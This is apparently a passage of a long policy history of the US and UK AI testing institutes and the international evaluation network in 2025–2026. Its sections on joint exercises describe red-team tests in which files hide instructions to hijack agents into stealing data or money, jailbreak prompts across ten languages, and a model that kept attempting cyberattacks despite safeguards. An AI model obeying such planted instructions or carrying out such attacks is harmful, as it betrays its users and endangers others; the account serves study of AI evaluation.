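| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CVE-Bench | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
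| Cyber: Cybench | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| Science: GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| General knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Lutnick's "dominates" seems to overstate the American lead in these figures. DeepSeek V3.1 trailed badly in cyber, but it beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on everything in the table except cyber. Kimi had the highest score on one mathematics test. The American lead was clear for the strongest closed models and for tasks that a model carries out as an agent, but much less so elsewhere.

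Kimi's political answers depended on the language of the question. In Chinese, they matched about 26% of the party's talking points, much like those of the most censored DeepSeek model. They matched 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of these matches. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones.

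Few people were using Kimi. A month after its release, it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single figure from many benchmarks, the testers borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. They treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is then

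p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties together from the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. Overall, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

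The gap was about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 60%. On a mostly private set of abstract reasoning problems, they scored 46% and 63%. This is fairly good evidence for private benchmarks, and partly answers Hartford.

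The eight-month figure does not show how uneven V4 Pro's performance was across subjects. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. A scale that gives each model a single ability score cannot represent this variation, and weighting the subjects differently would change the gap. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the tasks.

This time, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published the results without a triumphant quotation from Lutnick or any tests of censorship or hijacking.

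### How much the mandate explains the choice of Chinese models

NIST presented the first DeepSeek report as a response to Trump's Action Plan, and Lutnick credited the plan for it. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the NIST report could help members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. One of them, the Republican Darin LaHood, hoped it would win over more colleagues from both parties.

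The reports also helped CAISI gain political support. At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte praised the DeepSeek report and said his forthcoming Great American AI Act would give CAISI a legal basis, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Kratsios supported CAISI's mission at the same hearing but did not endorse the bill. After reports in June 2026 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the DeepSeek evaluations in a letter asking the White House to allow publication where possible. Evaluations of Chinese models gave Ted Budd, a Republican, a reason to defend a body that a Democratic administration had created.

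The institute might well have tested DeepSeek even if it had kept its old name. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after the last joint report with Britain, and the model quickly gained users. Results on open models are also easier to publish, because testers have no confidential arrangement with the developer to protect. Kyle had asked the British institute to test models from anywhere, and in July 2026 the two institutes jointly examined another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.

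That joint test covered only cyber capabilities. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models, with their safeguards turned off, averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems, which matters more for a model that anyone would soon be able to download.

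CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models. Its decision to report this suggests that CAISI did not exist only to discredit Chinese AI.

The new mandate therefore explains the censorship tests, the download counts and the word "adversary" better than it explains the interest in Chinese models. The mandate may also have affected what the public learned about American models. In 2024 the institute had published separate reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but its evaluations of Chinese models included American ones mainly for comparison. Readers could learn much more about how easy DeepSeek was to jailbreak than about the weaknesses of the products most Americans used.

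### Standards for agents and for systems in use

The standards work that Lutnick had promised attracted less attention. In early 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on AI agents. According to NIST, it aims to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence and that agents act securely for their users and work with other systems. The hijacking tests show why security matters, since an agent with access to someone's email can do a lot of damage if it treats a stranger's message as an instruction. A common standard could specify, for example, how agents check whose instructions they are following.

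CAISI's measurement work also produced two technical documents. AI 800-3 argues that testers should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, for example, the 70% score is exact for those questions but only an estimate of how the model would do on similar ones. The evaluation of V4 Pro followed this advice by stating its formula and margins of error.

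AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after their release. CAISI held workshops with practitioners and reviewed the research to learn what organisations already do and what they find difficult, so the paper is more a survey of the problem than a set of instructions. But it covers harm that testing before release would miss, such as when a system behaves differently once thousands of customers use it. This would count as safety work under the definition in Britain's 2023 founding paper.

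The old institute had also written guidelines, and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered models both before and after release. The new name gave more prominence to work the institute was already doing.

CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a service for federal agencies. CAISI still could not order a company to fix a model, but a buyer could use CAISI's test results to choose a different one.

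## The Network drops safety from its name, and the New Delhi summit, December 2025 to 2026

The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names by early December 2025, when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego. The Network, whose members come from nine countries and the EU, then dropped the word too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December from a draft document, and ministers confirmed it the next day in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network published its conclusions from the meeting in February 2026, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date of the renaming.

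The British government attributed the "re-focus" to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also repeated its argument that people adopt AI once they trust it, and said good measurement would build that trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted to "make trust the foundation of progress". The word "safety" appears in the announcement only in the old name.

The UK also became the Network's coordinator, a year after the US chaired its first meeting. Its main job for 2026 was to turn what members had learned into detailed guidance. The announcement included no new members, money or powers.

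### The old mission and the new description

| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Descriptions since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | The science behind evaluation |
| Testing | Common methods, possibly joint tests | "Internationally recognised approaches" to measuring capabilities |
| Guidance | Shared ways of interpreting test results | Best practice for outside evaluators |
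| Inclusion | Sharing information and tools with countries in all regions | No separate aim, though members want tests to cover more languages and cultures |
| Purpose | Understanding risks and reducing harm | Trust, adoption and economic benefits |

The testing aim changed least. The last row changed most, because members now justified the same tests by how they would help adoption. That may not change how testers do their daily work, but it could affect which tests members develop next. For example, a benchmark for customer service chatbots helps adoption much more than a test of whether a model can copy itself.

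### Why the Network changed its name

The circumstances suggest that the members gave up the word "safety" to keep the United States in the group, although none of them has said so publicly. The American institute helped lead the Network's first joint exercise in 2024. It is missing from the list of participants in the multilingual tests of February 2025, and it took no part in an exercise on AI agents that July, although American representatives attended the Network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. By December it was hosting the Network's meeting in San Diego.

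Two months later, the administration claimed credit for the Network. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST wrote that CAISI had founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before the name CAISI existed. It also wrote that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". American officials would have found it much harder to write this about a network of safety institutes. NIST also uses the term "measurement science" for its own work. When it dropped "safety" from the name of its research consortium in May 2026, it gave the consortium six task forces on "AI measurement science and evaluation", The National reported.

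The Network may also have changed its name to make room for bodies that are not safety institutes. By December 2025 these included the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office and France's INESIA. But the EU and France had both joined under the old name, and Kenya had joined before it had an institute. If members hoped a broader name would attract new countries, it had not done so by July 2026, when the Network still had ten members.

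The Network's members had concentrated on measurement from the beginning, so the new name would have been just as accurate a year earlier. They designed their 2024 pilot to focus on testing methods "rather than on producing novel or safety-oriented results", as Singapore AISI put it at the time. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a change of "mandate and name" and presented it as a real move towards measurement. Such a move may have contributed, but keeping Washington involved explains the timing better.

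### The joint exercises

The Network published three joint exercises under its old name. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercises. The table splits the July 2025 exercise into its two strands.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
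| Multilingual safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts, ten languages | Singapore, with checks by Japan and Australia |
| Agents: data leaks and fraud, July 2025 | One open and one closed model, unnamed | About 160 tasks, nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Agents: cyber, July 2025 | Two open models, unnamed | Two public sets of hacking tasks | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

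In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model on the same public benchmarks. They were comparing their testing methods, so they used some benchmarks they knew were too easy for the model. On the mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

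The reading test produced a wider gap, this time without anyone making a mistake. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the British institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The American testers had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions. Someone comparing a British score for one model with an American score for another could easily credit the model with a gain that came from the prompt.

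### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A language model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the ratings. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged across languages, one of the two tested models gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but does not identify which model got which score.

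Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The results come from one run per language and a few human reviewers, so small differences mean little.

The judge was unreliable. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer, but the human reviewer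 thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy.

Translation also caused problems. Canada handled Cantonese and judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts designed to catch copyright violations then stopped making sense, because works such as T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

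### Agents that use tools

The July 2025 exercise dealt with agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport
- an ordinary request in which a file or website contains hidden instructions to steal data or money
- an ordinary request with an unnoticed risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which includes a password

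The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone outside the test. Reviewers read each agent's full reasoning and actions as well as its final answer. An agent passed the first kind of task by refusing it. In the other two, refusing the user's ordinary request counted as a failure, so an agent could not get a good score by rejecting everything.

The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier chat tests, some scores had reached 99%. The members thought this might mean that agents are harder to make safe, but the earlier tests used different models and tasks. An agent that could not use its tools also failed the third kind of task, so the pass rate partly measures competence.

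The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* found that two language models acting as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to test agents with less human review, since a person needs a long time to read everything an agent did.

In the cyber strand, testers changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. One model became less accurate when they made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers warned that this might not hold for better models, and by summer 2026 the British institute was finding that extra computing power did change agents' scores. Faults in the test machines affected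 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered weaker agents' scores.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues reviewed every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people most likely to notice the errors had little control over how the judges worked.

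Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the exercises, so lack of money does not fully explain this. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Still, an institute that writes tasks for someone else's system cannot repeat the test when the next model comes out. They propose giving each participant direct access to the models and leadership of at least one part of the exercise. This would do more than sharing information and tools to make the 2024 aim of inclusion concrete.

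### The best-practice document

After San Diego, the Network's published work moved from joint tests to guidance. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the Network's members agreed. Most are general principles, such as setting a clear objective, making tests repeatable and reporting uncertainty. Members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

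The full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It does not cover agents, safeguards, how a model tends to behave, or whether a model helps people do harm. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, the subject members had chosen for joint guidance in 2024. These exclusions cover most of the work the British institute is best known for. Members said they might address other kinds of evaluation later, and planned to concentrate on agents next.

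The most detailed advice is about elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs at the level the tester wants to measure. A tester who refines a prompt on the same questions used for the final score will probably exaggerate the model's ability. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three groups:

1. a handful, typically two to five, for early experiments
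2. 70–80% for refining the prompts and settings
3. 20–30% for the final score, which the tester does not look at until the refining is finished

Dividing up the questions this way makes the final score less precise. With a benchmark of 200 questions, a tester might use four for experiments and 150 for refining, leaving 46 for the final score. If the model gets about 70% right, the standard error is almost seven percentage points, compared with about three if all 200 had counted toward the final score. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that someone with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for refining.

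Much of the remaining advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Testers should record every setting, run each question several times, check automated judges against human judges, and read the transcripts of failed attempts. They should also look for models that cheat, and turn off internet access where a test does not need it. The British institute's accident with internet access happened in the same month, during an agent test. The guidance did not cover agent tests, so the accident showed why members needed to address agents next.

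American work influenced the Network's guidance, which was based on several existing documents, "most notably" AI 800-2, CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmark tests. NIST had said in February that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The US therefore got an international audience for its methods, which may have been a better reason to stay in the Network than the new name.

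### What members had not settled

In February, members left five questions open, including whether evaluations should use a risk model, meaning a theory of how what they measure could lead to real harm. A tester worried about bioweapons, for example, might start with the steps in making one and ask where a chatbot could help. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. A mathematics benchmark does not, but in 2024 the members had presented understanding risk as a central purpose of their work. The open question about risk models is the best evidence that the Network changed more than its name, although it is only a question in a blog post, and the July guidance still gives misuse in cyberattacks as a possible reason for testing.

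Members wrote papers on three of the other questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute recommended publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would help people build weapons or bypass safeguards. France's institute advised testers with little money to start with the decision their results will inform, run a quick test, and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's institute discussed testing a complete product instead of only the model inside it. A bank's chatbot, for example, also has instructions, data and filters that affect what customers see. The remaining question was how flexible a standard template for reports should be.

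### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, from 16 to 20 February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described a decisive shift from discussing hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The French had already moved in that direction, but the Indian government had different priorities. It wanted poorer countries to have affordable access to computing power, models and data, and it presented India as a counterweight to the US and China.

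India also wanted investment. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said the country had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments (NewsX, 2026), while Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment at $200 billion. Both figures are well above the €109 billion that Emmanuel Macron announced in Paris, though all three are pledges.

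The declaration covers seven themes, among them skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. The word "safety", which appeared four times in the Paris statement, does not appear in the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Under the theme "secure and trusted AI", governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and "industry-led voluntary measures". They did not mention misuse, loss of control, AI safety institutes or the Network.

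The declaration's signatories came closest to addressing testing when they recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone can adapt. It could help a new institute that cannot afford to write its own tests, but it would not give that institute access to unreleased models. Companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which included evaluations in more languages and settings, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). The Network had been working on evaluation across languages since its pilot, when Llama did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English.

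### Why Washington and London signed this time

The embassy's list names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91 by 24 February. The signatories included China, Russia and all ten members of the Network. Two of those members, the US and the UK, had refused to sign the declaration in Paris.

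The New Delhi declaration required very little of the governments that signed it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short text. Governments often did no more than "take note" of a project, and they promised to respect national sovereignty. American officials had reportedly disliked the Paris statement's references to inclusivity and diversity, and neither word appears in the New Delhi text. The administration could sign without accepting any new limit on American companies.

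Britain's signature in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its objections in Paris about governance and national security. The New Delhi text has less on governance than the Paris one, and only one vague sentence on security, about understanding "potential security aspects". If those were Britain's real objections in 2025, they should have applied again. Its decision to sign makes it more likely that it had been following Washington in Paris, though ministers may also have wanted to avoid offending India.

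Across the three summits that produced a general declaration open to all participants, the number of signatories rose while the commitments on testing weakened. At Bletchley, 28 countries named the dangers they wanted to study. In New Delhi, three times as many agreed on a text that assigned no tasks to their institutes. The Network planned to meet at the summit to compare lessons and set priorities, but its own members set its work programme.

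### Institutes that kept "safety" in their names

Singapore's and Canada's institutes still had "safety" in their names in July 2026, when they published their papers on evaluation. Japan's and South Korea's also used the word when they reported on the joint exercises. Even the EU AI Office has a safety unit, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

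Australia had no institute when the British and American ones changed their names. By July 2026 it had an Australian AI Safety Institute, which contributed to the Network's guidance, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). A government could therefore still put "safety" in a new institute's name and cooperate with the United States. India, which announced its own safety institute in 2025, remained outside the Network, although members tested agents in Hindi and Telugu.

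The institutes do different work, but their names do not closely predict which ones work on safety and which on security. Singapore led the tests of data leaks and fraud, and the renamed British institute led the cyber tests, but Britain's institute also has its own team working on fraud, and Australia helped to run the cyber tests. Both renamed institutes and those that kept their names moved from testing chatbots to testing agents in 2025, so better models are a more likely reason for that shift than new names.

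The divergence is clearer on AI-generated content. In June 2025, the US institute's list of tasks dropped the labelling of such content. A month later, Australia and Canada published a research agenda for the Network on managing the risks of AI-generated content. Both governments still described their work as AI safety, but Canada had funded work on the subject before any of the renamings, so its institute may have been continuing with a subject it already knew.

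A larger difference was in access to models. The joint exercises used models that any member could test, either open ones or closed ones already on the market. The British and American institutes could also test some models before release, as they had under their old names.

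## Testing agreements, a halt to publication and a third name in Washington, April to December 2026

Collin Burns was director of CAISI for four days in April 2026. He had joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, and officials removed him once the White House realised this, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

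Chris Fall took over about a week after the Post's report. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Donald Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. He resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, became CAISI's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

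Officials could have defended removing Burns as a way to avoid a conflict of interest, since he would have been judging his former employer and its competitors. But many people who know how to build a frontier model learned it at a company the institute tests, so an administration that turns away anyone from one of the leading developers has fewer experts to choose from.

### Agreements with five developers

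On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Together with its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these allowed it to test models from five leading American developers before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments, where a weapons specialist could ask a model secret questions.

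CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Howard Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. These political texts from 2025 had therefore changed the institute's agreements with companies as well as its tasks. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The day before, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering stronger oversight, perhaps including clearance of new models before release.

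By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately gave Reuters a reason. NIST had already emailed the same text to its subscribers, so the deletion hid very little.

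### Forty evaluations and five reports

NIST wrote in the announcement that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. Most of these evaluations never became public reports. "Such evaluations" could also include assessments of models already on the market, so the figure is not a count of pre-deployment tests.

By then the institute had published five major reports on particular models. Two were the joint reports with Britain on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and three were on Chinese models, the last of them on 1 May. If each report counts as one evaluation, the institute had kept at least 35 evaluations private. The number may be higher, because NIST may have left the tests of Chinese models out of its total, as their developers had no agreement with CAISI.

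CAISI left most of its results unpublished even before anyone told it to stop publishing. It had not published a separate report on an American model since December 2024.

### Mythos as a reason for testing and for secrecy

Anthropic's Mythos increased the demand for government testing. In spring 2026 the British institute found that Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic held back a full public release and let a limited group of organisations use the model to look for security flaws. US officials said they wanted early access to advanced models to identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, and Reuters named Mythos as one of the systems behind their concern.

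The same abilities made officials more cautious about publishing. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software, defenders have a reason to examine it early, while they can still repair the flaws. But a hostile government could learn from a detailed test report which model to steal, and criminals could learn which safeguards to attack. Publishing was less worrying in 2024, when the models the institute tested could not solve the hardest hacking puzzles.

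Mythos also brought more powerful agencies into AI testing. While models were mediocre at hacking, a small team at a standards agency could test them without much interference. Once they were good enough at it to threaten banks and power companies, the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to be in charge of the testing.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after postponing it. The final version asked for 30 days of government access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, so Defense One titled its report *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

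Much of the order is about protecting government computers and repairing flaws in software. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The part that affected CAISI was a voluntary review of new models. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works like this:

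1. Federal agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

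The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which is earlier than some press accounts implied. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the company can refuse at any stage, because the order explicitly does not create a licence or any other compulsory clearance.

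| Task | Who runs it | CAISI's place |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Not named; the agencies consult the director of NIST |
| Threshold for covered models | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | Not named |
| Voluntary access for the government | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Not named; the agencies consult the director of NIST |
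| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with advice from cyber and defence officials | Not named |

CAISI could take part in this system only through the head of its parent agency, or as one of the "other agencies" that the organisers could choose to involve. This was a demotion, because the Action Plan had told CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks. However, the new review covers only cyber capabilities. Trump left biology, chemistry and loss of control with CAISI and did not create a similar process for them.

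Giving the NSA a large role made sense because it has classified knowledge of real attacks and far more specialists than an office with $10 million a year, and its experts had already helped the institute test o1. Leaving CAISI out of the text is harder to justify. Some officials believed the order was giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in June.

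The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected on different grounds. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2026, argues that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and Pentagon contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Another assessor would need time, though, which would be hard to find in a 30-day review.

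### A framework that the public could not read

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time and were discussing the next steps. Three days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential.

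The most likely explanation is the order itself, in which Trump had required the benchmarks to be classified. A public threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it. The framework also had to protect developers' intellectual property and include nondisclosure rules.

These reasons apply to some parts of the framework more than others. The government could explain how a hospital or bank becomes a trusted partner without revealing any test questions. In October the Federation of American Scientists still could not find any public criteria for choosing partners and wanted NIST to publish some. Without published criteria, a company that doesn't get early access cannot tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right contacts.

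### The instruction to stop publishing

Citing unnamed sources, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, a week after the order, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

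The instruction affected publication more than testing, because CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. It came days after OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, called for a stronger CAISI.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI had earned the trust of the leading developers. But he accepted much of the security case, calling the NSA's expertise critical and warning that adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage it with poisoned data. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with publication "to the extent possible".

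Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter, which the committee's Democrats (2026) published, Khanna blamed the administration for CAISI's unstable leadership and asked why it had removed the web page about the testing agreements. His main complaint was that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He pointed out that Trump's own Action Plan called for it to publish such results "as appropriate".

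The security case for withholding those results is weak, since a model's score for repeating party slogans would not help anyone attack a power station. But the June instruction may not be why they were missing. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published five weeks before the Journal's story, already had no censorship results. CAISI may have decided on its own to focus on capabilities.

Khanna's letter also cites evidence that the halt was incomplete. In July NIST posted on its website the joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, including its performance in simulated cyberattacks. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or for work with an ally. Secrecy would also have achieved less in this case, because anyone would soon be able to download and test the model.

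The British institute's record is a better argument against a complete halt. It published findings on Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the same year that Washington told CAISI to stop publishing, and it has long kept the details of its most sensitive tests private. A tester can report that a model completed a simulated attack without explaining how. A short public summary would give attackers little help but could show a company choosing between two models which one had weaker safeguards.

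### A new word for AI

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order applies to websites, letters, reports and policy documents, but not to statutory documents. The White House argued that modern systems could do much more than imitate human intelligence. Trump later said the technology was "not artificial, it's super", and called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

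NIST complied quickly. Its web page on artificial intelligence, first published in 2017, is now called *Super intelligence* and was last changed on 30 September, the day after the order.

The institute had adopted its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), by 16 October, when the name appeared on a publication. Officials did more than replace "AI" with "SI", which would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The new acronym sounds almost the same as CAISI. The new name puts "innovation" before "standards", but nothing suggests that the institute rearranged its work to match.

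The new vocabulary left the institute's legal powers unchanged. In the order, Trump defined Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so an email filter could count as Super Intelligence. But AI developers usually use the word to mean a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. Such systems may not exist yet, so a reader who understood CAISSI's name in that sense would misunderstand what it studies.

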